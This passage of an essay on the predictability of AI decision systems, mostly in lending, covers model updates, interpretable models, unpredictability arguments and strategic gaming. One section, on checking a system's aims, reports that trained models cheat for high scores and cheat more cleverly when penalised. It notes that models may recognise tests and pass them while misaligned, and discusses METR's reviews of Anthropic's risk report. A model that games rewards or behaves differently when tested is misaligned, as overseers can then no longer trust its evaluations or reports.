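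The maths results are more encouraging because a model can't make more new errors than it makes errors in total. If the bank's new model were right on 99 of 100 kinds of case, at most one could be a new error. As models improve, updates should therefore overturn fewer correct decisions, although the few new errors that remain will still be in cases nobody is checking.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) separated real changes from luck more carefully by having small models answer each of 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Most of these changes were drastic, and half changed the number of correct answers by at least nine out of ten. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but did worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of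 the average might have ended up with a worse model for its purposes. Llama 3.1 instead did worse than Llama 3 in physics.

In the Llama comparison, when each model answered each question only once, a quarter of the apparent changes were noise, and the test missed 42% of the questions whose answers had really changed. Sheng and Lu also relied on single answers, so their rates probably include some noise. A bank that tests a new language model by running each old application through it once would also see false changes and miss real ones.

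### Making updates less disruptive

Designers can train a new model to preserve its predecessor's correct decisions. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

When λ is zero, training does not push the new model to resemble the old one. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily than old ones. On data about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, raising λ at first made updates considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, because the new model also learned the old one's mistakes.

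A model can keep most of its good behaviour with little loss of performance, but keeping all of it usually means a larger loss. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes one reason, which is that protecting old categories can leave a system worse at the new ones it has to learn. A bank that begins lending to self-employed people might face this trade-off if it wants its model to treat salaried applicants exactly as before.

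Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the update to each user's experience, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by much more for some users. This might suit a doctor with a personal AI assistant. In a bank, an applicant's result could depend on which loan officer opened the file, which would make decisions less predictable for the applicant.

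Other researchers average the weights of the old and new models, which *RAGFlip* (2026) describes as a way to reduce flips while preserving gains. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes systems that keep the old model's predictions available and choose between old and new case by case. Choosing correctly is difficult. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of cases that looked riskiest back to the old model. In one programming test, this caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it caught 31% but left accuracy unchanged, because the old model introduced as many errors as it corrected. They also picked their warning signs after seeing the results, so a bank that had to pick beforehand might do worse.

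Giving notice requires no new technology. In the example with 100 kinds of case, suppose the bank announces the three new errors and waits 30 days before switching, so that staff are ready. Staff do 150 more checks because of the delay, but it prevents 180 wrong decisions, which are as harmful as 3,600 extra checks. However, the bank can only announce errors it knows about, and it has no repayment records for people it refused. Bansal and colleagues also warn that it is often impossible to summarise an update's changes in a way people can understand.

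Applicants need a different kind of protection, since they can't check anything. For three months after a switch, the bank could run both versions and approve anyone whom either version accepts. In the earlier example, a new version turned 200 approvals out of 10,000 into refusals. If 10% of those 200 people defaulted, compared with 3% of other borrowers, honouring the old approvals would lead to 14 more defaults than lending to 200 other borrowers. That seems a reasonable trade-off for not changing the rules on people who have already paid for a valuation. Honouring the old approvals would be a bad idea if the bank was replacing the old version because that version discriminated.

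### Do readable models predict worse?

Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, summarised a view that was common at the time. Many of AI's most powerful methods, such as neural networks, were thought to be among its least transparent, while more transparent methods, such as decision trees and simple formulas, predicted less well. Muehlhauser doubted these categories. He thought a system with 200 written rules may be transparent, but wasn't sure that one with 100,000 is. He also asked how much a system's transparency depends on the quality of the interface people use to inspect it.

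In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on structured data (data in which each column means something on its own, such as income or missed payments). One of her examples is a short set of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, on records from a Florida county. The rules predict another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They aren't obviously fair, since they use age and sex, but a defendant can see that they do and object.

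Rudin also offered a reason to expect such results. The statistician Leo Breiman had pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are enough such models, some are likely to be simple. Whether people repay a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that no application form can record, so extra complexity soon stops helping. Small differences in accuracy are also hard to measure. If a model is right about 80% of 1,000 past loans, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, though comparing two models on the same loans narrows it somewhat.

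The same idea may explain why Bansal and colleagues could make updates more compatible while losing little accuracy. If many models are about equally accurate, designers can choose one that agrees with the old model. Beyond some level of agreement, no such model is left, and designers have to give up accuracy.

### The recent evidence on tables

Older comparisons mostly supported Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. For example, if a complex model reduced the error rate from 30% to 20%, a simple one that achieved 90% of that improvement would reduce it to 21%.

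The readable models that do best today are mostly additive. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, uses learned curves to give an applicant points for each fact, gives points for some pairs of facts, and adds them all up. An auditor can plot the curve for any fact, or look up how many points an applicant loses for each former address. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared a new generation of additive models with black-box models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call those results strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found no strict trade-off.

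Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, found almost no gap between EBMs and gradient boosting on 24 real datasets. The measure was how often a model correctly ranks a random pair of cases with different outcomes, such as a borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. LightGBM, a gradient boosting model, averaged 90.94% and EBMs averaged 90.80%. Krishnamoorthy's own, more compact model did slightly worse than gradient boosting but had 14 to 28 times fewer parts for a person to inspect.

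Interpretable models vary widely in performance, however. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to every category. A basic linear formula nearly matched XGBoost, another popular form of gradient boosting, on one dataset (0.701 versus 0.716) but scored far lower on another (0.476 versus 0.942). The XNNTab model, a neural network designed to be fully interpretable, came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. A bank that tries only the simplest formula may therefore greatly overestimate how much performance it must give up to use a readable model.

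Finding a good interpretable model takes work. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks that predict a number, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and one other method usually did best. For yes-or-no tasks such as approving a loan, the ranking varied between datasets, and the researchers couldn't predict it. Methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". A bank would have to try several methods, but that is little extra work for a system that will decide thousands of mortgages.

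Most of these studies compared readable models with gradient boosting or older neural networks, and gradient boosting is no longer the strongest method. The October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* covers 51 datasets and reports both Elo and "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, averaged across datasets. Lower improvability is better.

| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Improvability |
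| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | No | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | No | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear formula | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

EBMs are still close to gradient boosting, but both are now well behind the tabular foundation models. An EBM that ranks 908 of 1,000 pairs correctly gets 92 wrong, and reducing that error by 20.6% would leave 73 wrong. Switching to LightGBM in Krishnamoorthy's comparison would have corrected only one or two pairs in 1,000, while the best available method might correct 19. This is a rough guide because the two studies used different datasets, but it does mean the engineering objection is stronger than it was in 2019.

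It is uncertain how much of that gain a lender would get. Erickson and colleagues chose datasets in which the order of the records doesn't matter, whereas a lender has to make predictions about next year's borrowers from last year's, perhaps after a rise in unemployment. Kumo-Tabular's lead over LightGBM is smaller on the 98 yes-or-no and category tasks of a second benchmark, BeyondArena, where its rating implies that it should win on about 82% of datasets.

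A model can also score well on a test because it has learned a misleading pattern. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals had given them intensive care. A model that sent them home would have scored well on the same records and caused deaths. The researchers could see and remove the problem because their additive model displayed the effect of asthma separately. If an opaque model performs better on past data, part of its lead may come from similar patterns that nobody has found.

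Tabular foundation models also change more easily. They read a table of past cases along with each new one, so a bank can alter their decisions by adding last month's loans to the table, without retraining the model. *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled or unrepresentative rows can silently make predictions worse. To keep decisions stable, a bank would have to freeze the table as well as the model.

### Text and images

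Rudin's argument applies to data in which each column is meaningful on its own. A single pixel of a scan or letter of an applicant's email means almost nothing by itself, so adding up points for each would not work. For text and images, designers usually have to choose between a neural network and a much weaker system, so the older view that Muehlhauser summarised still largely holds.

A lender can often avoid the choice by splitting the work between two models. A language model could read payslips and bank statements and fill in a form, and an EBM could make the decision from the form. The applicant could check the figures, and an auditor could read the rule applied to them. If the lender published the rule and kept it unchanged for some months, applicants could also plan around it. The lender would lose anything else the language model might have inferred from the documents. For a mortgage,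 that may be good, because an applicant's writing style could easily become a proxy for race or class.

### When the objection wins

The engineering objection to predictability is strongest where people don't plan around individual decisions. Honest customers don't plan their purchases around a bank's fraud detector, so the bank can replace it whenever a better one is available, provided that the staff who handle its alerts get some warning. Patients don't plan around the software that reads their scans either. A chess program is an extreme case, because limiting it to moves its designers could foresee would only make it play worse.

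Where people do plan, the gain has to exceed the value of their reliance. Suppose an update would correct 500 wrong decisions among 10,000 applicants and get 200 wrong that the old version got right. Let each correct decision be worth 1 unit. Let *f* be the share of those 200 people who had spent money because they expected the old answer, and *c* the extra loss each of them suffers. The net benefit is:

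300 − 200 × *f* × *c*

The update is worthwhile if *f* × *c* is below 1.5. If only one in ten people had relied on the old version, the extra loss would have to be more than 15 times the value of a correct decision to outweigh the gain. If nine in ten had, it would have to be more than about 1.7 times that value. This calculation ignores people who had planned around the old version's mistakes. The settled rule in the contract example had a similar limit.

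For an opaque network, *f* is usually small because hardly anyone could have known what it would decide. Refusing to update such a network mainly preserves its mistakes, so the engineer is right to object. But a lender can also keep *f* small by never telling anyone how it decides. It could then replace its model every week and truthfully say that it had upset nobody's plans, though applicants would have made plans if they could. A fair comparison would therefore be between the better model and a published rule that people had been given time to use, to determine whether the extra accuracy is worth more than the plans the rule would have let them make.

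## Can a system be relied on when nobody can foresee what it will do?

A lender can publish a rule only if somebody can write it down, which isn't possible for some systems. Shortly after asking for predictability, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If machines could only do exactly as they were told, its programmers would have had to store a move for every position that might come up, and there are far too many positions for that. The stored moves would also have been the ones the programmers thought best, and since they weren't world champions, such a program couldn't have beaten Kasparov.

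Instead, Deep Blue's programmers made it look ahead through possible moves and replies, score the positions it reached, and choose the move that led to the best ones. It worked out the consequences of a move more accurately than they could, so they couldn't tell what it would play.

Requiring predictability can defeat a system's purpose, which is a harder problem than a loss of accuracy. A bank that keeps an older model because it is more predictable may lose some accuracy, but the model still works. Programmers who build a chess program may want it to play better than they do. If they could foresee its every move, it would play no better than them.

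### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its specific behaviour, such as how it would respond to a particular attack on its king, but they had good reason to think that its moves would tend towards winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the first kind of prediction local and the second non-local.

A prediction about the outcome can still be wrong. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by four points to two, as Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) therefore claim more modestly, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that inspecting Deep Blue could not alone show that it would beat Kasparov, but might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

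Yudkowsky developed the idea further in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. The article asks the reader to guess Deep Blue's next move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one it will choose, you might give each a probability of 5%. Imagine a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You would make the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If each random move had a one in ten chance of being a serious blunder, RandomBlue would have only about a 1.5% chance of playing 40 moves without one.

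A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas one from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work across many fields as people do, designers can predict only the outcome of the system's actions. The designers of a nuclear reactor can list what might go wrong inside it, such as a failed valve, and make each event harmless. A general system will meet situations its designers can't list, so they can't list the right behaviour for each. They would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, for example as whatever doesn't harm people, and the system would have to predict those consequences itself.

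Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this puts the designer in an awkward position. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but promises that the design is very safe. They don't see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general system. Since "we must verify what the system is trying to do", an inspection might confirm that it is looking for solutions people would consider ethical, but not which solution it will find.

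They warn that an assurance is trustworthy only if it comes from a procedure that never declares an unsafe system safe. They compare an engineer without such a procedure to an alchemist who promises that the Philosopher's Stone will turn lead into gold but can't explain how.

### How much is impossible to predict?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

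Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict a system's specific actions "precisely and consistently". The proof allows partial prediction, because someone could foresee half of a system's decisions without being as smart as the system. Yampolskiy accepts this, and also accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour.

The proof also assumes that the person makes the prediction unaided. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a minute would need about 68,000 years to reproduce a move that took it three minutes. The task is easy with a computer. For example, a loan applicant can learn what a bank's network would decide by typing her figures into the bank's online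 form, even if she can't judge credit herself.

A third assumption is that the decision depends on the system's intelligence. Noughts and crosses is so simple that a child who knows the best moves can anticipate any perfect opponent. A promise can also make a decision predictable. If a superintelligent loan officer promised to approve everyone with a 20% deposit, and kept its promises, applicants could predict its decision without being clever.

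Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. This doesn't follow, because a person can rule out an action without knowing which of the others a system will choose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

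Other impossibility arguments rely on a result from computer science that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a given thing. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that no general method can decide whether any possible program behaves like a calculator, either. Engineers can still make reliable calculators because they only have to understand the ones they build.

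Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer their own argument, which is that an intelligent system can't be certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If a simple method could predict whether the system would behave safely, the system could apply the method to itself and skip the deliberation. They conclude that no such method can exist. But people often know the limits of a decision before they make it. Someone choosing a restaurant doesn't yet know where she will eat, but she knows she won't rob the restaurant. The argument may show that nobody can predict every decision of an intelligent system without going through the deliberation, but it doesn't rule out knowing what the system will refrain from doing.

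### Work that anyone can check

People can sometimes rely on a system without predicting its behaviour or knowing its aims, because they can check what it produces. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, for its work on the problem.

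The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a map of three numbers for which this fails. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different inputs produce the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Nobody could recover the input from that output, so nothing can undo the map. The last of the three output numbers comes from this formula:

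2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 0 − 0 − 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 | 0 |

The other two output numbers also match, and working out the determinant takes a little longer. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder, because 1,329 coefficients have to cancel to make the determinant constant, and a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust. Tao thinks trying possibilities one after another would have been highly unlikely to work.

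A false counterexample would have failed the arithmetic that Fable's passed, so nobody had to foresee what Fable would write or know whether it was trying to solve the problem or just to please Alpöge.

Most proofs are much longer, but computers can check those too. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used one called Isabelle/HOL to check the map on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). People still have to check that the statement they gave the computer means what they intended, but that is far less work than following a long proof.

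This is the best case for relying on unforeseeable work, and it depends on how easily the work can be checked. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that AI can produce thousands of theories for a scientific problem, so the bottleneck is now verifying them (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). Outside mathematics, verification can be slow and misleading. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, was less accurate than the older Earth-centred model. Comparing only their predictions would have favoured the worse theory.

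*Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that every cancer patient would accept an AI-discovered treatment that nobody understood if it had succeeded in a large randomised trial. Doctors already use cancer drugs, such as docetaxel, whose workings they still debate. The trial replaces an explanation, as in London's argument about aspirin. But a trial tests a treatment on a group of patients, so it can't show whether the drug will work for a particular patient.

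### Why a refusal has no such check

A loan refusal is harder to check than a drug, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Even for the people it accepts, one result proves little. If the system gives a borrower a 5% chance of default and she defaults, the estimate may still have been right, since about one in 20 such borrowers can be expected to default.

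To test the figure, the bank has to look at many similar borrowers. If the true risk were 8%, a group of 100 would have about eight defaults instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A group of 1,000 would have about 80 instead of 50, which would be strong evidence that the system was wrong. The bank can therefore check the system's forecasts for large groups, but it can't check the decision about one applicant in the same way, however much data it has.

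A custody ruling is even less like a proof, because the court sees how the child's life turns out with one parent and never sees the alternative. Parents in court also often disagree about what would count as the right answer, so even seeing both outcomes might not settle whether a child was better off close to her grandparents or at a better school. Mathematicians, by contrast, had agreed what would count as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture long before anyone found one.

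Parts of these decisions can be checked. A clerk can compare the income on the application with a payslip, and a lawyer can look up the cases that a ruling cites. To make a whole refusal checkable, a lender would first have to write down what makes a refusal correct. If it published that standard, applicants could usually use it to predict the decision before they applied, and the check was supposed to replace that predictability.

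### Checking what a system is trying to do

If nobody can check a system's decision, the remaining option is to check its aim, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose. This is harder for a learned system than it was for Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers built its search for winning positions themselves, so they knew its aim, whereas a learned system gets its aims, if it has any, from training.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the problem with a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. It might have learned to solve mazes, or it might have learned to seek red floors. Its behaviour in the maze would be the same either way, but if it had learned to seek red floors and was given a pot of red paint, it might start painting the ground. They argue that you can't use a system's goals to predict its behaviour if you have to predict its behaviour to find out its goals.

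This is too strong as a claim that nobody can ever learn a system's aims, since researchers can also study a network's internal activity and test it in situations unlike its training. But it explains why a system's good behaviour during training is weak evidence of its aims. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a common method for training language models on human feedback, thinks the problem is already serious. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.

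The most detailed attempts to verify a system's aims concern catastrophic risks rather than decisions such as loans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned, meaning that they have harmful aims, across many situations without anyone having noticed. The report relies on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, details of how the current models were trained, and direct tests of those models. Anthropic says that each kind of evidence, taken alone, shows at most that such misalignment is "unlikely".

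Combining weak evidence is reasonable only if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose two tests each miss one in ten misaligned models. If their failures are unrelated, only one misaligned model in 100 will pass both. But if a misaligned model passes whenever it recognises that it is being tested, the same models may pass both tests, and the second would then add nothing. Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the report's limitations, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

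METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

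This isn't yet an assurance about aims by Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard, because a method that might miss a higher risk could declare an unsafe system safe. The reviewers' confidence is closer to a novice's confidence that a chess program won't knock over the board, which is justified only as long as the program has no arm.

That kind of confidence may not last long. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*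 that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests.

A network that only scores loan applications raises few of these worries, because its only output is a number. They matter more when a lender gives the whole job to a language model, which could learn to write files that look well reasoned to its supervisors instead of making good decisions.

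### What the applicant would get

Suppose a bank could prove that its system's actual goal was to lend to people who would repay. The bank's shareholders would then have the kind of assurance that Deep Blue's programmers had. Shareholders don't care which applicants get loans, as long as the loans do well as a whole.

The applicant cares about one decision. If she knows only that the bank approves 60% of people like her, its excellent system is no more useful to her plans than a lottery with the same odds, just as Deep Blue and RandomBlue look alike to someone trying to guess the next move. The bank would see the difference between the system and the lottery in its accounts. Knowing the system's goal wouldn't help her plan either. Kasparov knew what Deep Blue was trying to do, but that didn't help him choose his own moves.

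Knowing how often a system decides well is still useful. In the earlier example, people knew this about the court that decided every contract afresh, and the court would have served them better than the settled rule if it had made fewer mistakes. A sufficiently good system could therefore serve people better on average than a predictable one, even though some would still spend money on plans that its decisions then upset.

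Assurance about outcomes works best when the person affected shares the system's aim and doesn't have to plan around its decisions, as when a program reads a patient's scan. Neither condition usually holds for a loan applicant or parents fighting over custody.

Designers can also make a system partly predictable by constraining it. Kasparov couldn't predict Deep Blue's next move, but he could be certain that it wouldn't move a rook diagonally. The lender's public guarantee of approval described earlier would give similar certainty to applicants who met its terms. But the lender would have to accept some people whom the system would rightly have refused, and the guarantee wouldn't help applicants who fell just outside its terms. A family court could guarantee much less. It might promise never to separate young siblings, but most parents would still have to wait for the ruling.

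## Does a decision rule that people can foresee become easier to game?

A public guarantee of approval also shows dishonest applicants what to fake. If a lender promises a mortgage to anyone with a 20% deposit, someone who has saved 12% can borrow the rest from a relative, show the bank the balance, and return the money once the loan comes through. This is gaming, which means changing what a system measures about you to get a better decision, without changing what the measure stands for. The lender wanted to know whether the applicant could save, and a balance that includes borrowed money doesn't show that.

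Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for predictability in one paragraph and robustness against manipulation in the next, but they don't discuss whether the two might conflict. The two hardly conflict in their example of a luggage scanner. Passengers already know that pistols are forbidden. A smuggler needs to know which shape makes the scanner miss a pistol, and honest passengers have no use for that information. In lending, honest and dishonest applicants want the same information, because an honest applicant can use the 20% figure to work out how much to save, and a dishonest one can use it to work out how much to borrow for a week.

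### An argument for being hard to predict

Chris Santos-Lang, who has designed computer systems for government and industry, is often cited for the opposite view to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's. Summaries of a paper he published in 2002 credit him with two arguments for using genetic algorithms and neural networks. One is that a society has to be able to revise its norms over time. The other is that hackers find people harder to exploit than machines, because nobody is ever completely transparent or predictable.

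The argument about hackers comes from those summaries, which call for some caution. Santos-Lang has since written that readers misunderstood the positive part of the paper, on how AI could be responsible. He also changed his mind about some of it. In a 2011 note, also titled *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences*, he writes that feedback showed him that pessimism about the morality of learning machines is no more justified than pessimism about the morality of our own children.

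Santos-Lang makes a related case in *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), though he doesn't mention hackers. He sorts machines by how they evaluate options. "Institutional" machines, such as calculators, apply fixed rules and give exact, predictable output. "Gadfly" machines use randomness to generate alternatives, so nobody can predict them. He thinks a society needs both, along with two other types, much as a population with several blood types can survive more kinds of plague. His evidence is that every society that lasted into modern times has been diverse in this way. But he doesn't check whether the societies that died out were just as diverse, so this evidence doesn't show that diversity helps a society survive.

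One of Santos-Lang's examples shows how norms can change without making decisions unpredictable. In an imagined trading program, one part alters the trading rules at random, and another applies them exactly. The program tests each altered set in simulated trading and keeps it if it would have made more profit. Santos-Lang points out that the rules would stagnate if the first part were predictable and might get worse if the second part were random. A bank could likewise experiment freely on old applications while judging new ones by a published rule, and announce any change in advance.

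Using different systems offers some protection against cheats. Suppose a forged payslip has a 10% chance of fooling any one system. If ten banks share one system, the forger has a 10% chance of fooling all ten. If they use ten unrelated systems, the chance of fooling all of them falls to one in ten billion, but the chance of fooling at least one rises to 65%. Variety therefore protects the banks from all being fooled at once, but it helps a forger who needs only one loan. Banks can also have this variety while each remains predictable.

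### When faking is worth the cost

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of how people adjust to a known rule. The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school that used this to choose pupils would soon be admitting children whose parents had bought many books and left them unread. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

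In the model, the designer first publishes a rule. Each person then works out the easiest change to their measured features that would get them accepted, and makes it if the benefit outweighs the effort. The designer wants a rule that still sorts people by what they were like before they changed anything.

Suppose that a lender wants to approve everyone with a true score of 70 or more and publishes that threshold. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point of score costs 0.2 to fake. An applicant at 67 gains by faking the missing points, which cost 0.6, but an applicant at 64 would lose because the cost is 1.2. An applicant at 65 breaks even. Assuming that people who break even fake the points, everyone at 65 or above passes.

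The lender can respond by raising the threshold to 75:

| True score | Cost of passing at 70 | Cost of passing at 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 1.2 (not worth it) | 2.2 (not worth it) |
| 65 | 1.0 | 2.0 (not worth it) |
| 69 | 0.2 | 1.2 (not worth it) |
| 70 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 72 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 74 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 |

Now only people at 70 or above pass, as the lender originally wanted. But applicants at 70 to 74, who already deserved approval, have to spend money on faking a higher score. With one applicant at each score, the old threshold led the five people at 65 to 69 to spend a total of 3 units on faking, and the new one makes the five people at 70 to 74 spend the same amount. The person at 70 spends everything the loan was worth, and anyone in this group who refuses to fake on principle gets no loan. In 2019 Milli and colleagues studied this "social burden", which is what qualified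 people must spend to be approved under a rule designed to withstand gaming.

The higher threshold works this neatly only because everyone in the example faces the same cost. If a well-advised applicant can fake points at a cost of 0.1 each, he can fake up to ten and will pass with a true score of 65. An applicant whose cost is 0.5 per point can fake only two, and she will fail with a true score of 72. No single threshold accepts her and rejects him. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) analyses this problem for employers, who have to commit to a hiring rule while AI widens the differences in how well people can manipulate their applications. Its measure of social welfare includes what applicants spend.

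Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design nearly optimal rules when the costs of gaming have a simple structure, as with buying books, where going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. They proved that for costs in general, even coming close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was significantly off.

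### What secrecy does to accuracy

Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from the decisions themselves, though they allow that some systems may not work well without secrecy. Before the German credit agency SCHUFA published its criteria, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer the agency's credit score.

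Secrecy can also make a system less accurate. Suppose the lender raises its threshold to 75 to allow for gaming without telling anyone, so applicants still believe it is 70. The applicant at 72 sees no reason to raise their score and is refused. The applicant at 67 pays 0.6 to reach 70 and is also refused. All five qualified people at 70 to 74 are refused loans. If the lender had published the new threshold, it would have made no mistakes.

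Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is secret − error rate when the same rule is public

Researchers measured the effect of keeping a decision rule secret using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, and six facts that borrowers could change, such as how much of their card limit they were using. They trained a rule of the kind Hardt and colleagues designed, then simulated applicants who had to guess it from other people's results. When applicants had seen only a few results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. After applicants had seen 4,096 results each, far more than a real borrower would ever see, the increase was still about 4 points. When applicants had little information, the secret rule wrongly refused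 about half of the qualified applicants whom the public version would have approved.

Such well-informed guesses do so much harm because people who adjust to a rule do only as much as they think they have to, so they cluster around where they believe the cutoff is. If the guess is even slightly off, the whole group may land on the wrong side.

Some of the harm depended on whom people knew. Prosper also had a social network, and Ghalme and colleagues simulated what its users would learn from their contacts. One user would have been approved as she was, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application, which lost her the loan. Another could have qualified by making a reasonable change to the application, but had few contacts, overestimated the change needed and gave up. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a related finding, that keeping a rule secret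 can be unfair to some groups when people learn about it mainly from others like themselves.

These results count against keeping a rule secret when it is designed to withstand gaming. In the simulation, the public version of the robust rule was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to people who never adjusted. A lender with an ordinary secret rule would therefore lose nothing as long as applicants stayed ignorant of it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy improved accuracy, making the "price of opacity" negative. Their test measured accuracy against the site's own risk ratings, not whether people repaid. The results do show that a lender can't assume secrecy is the safe choice.

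### Adjustments worth encouraging

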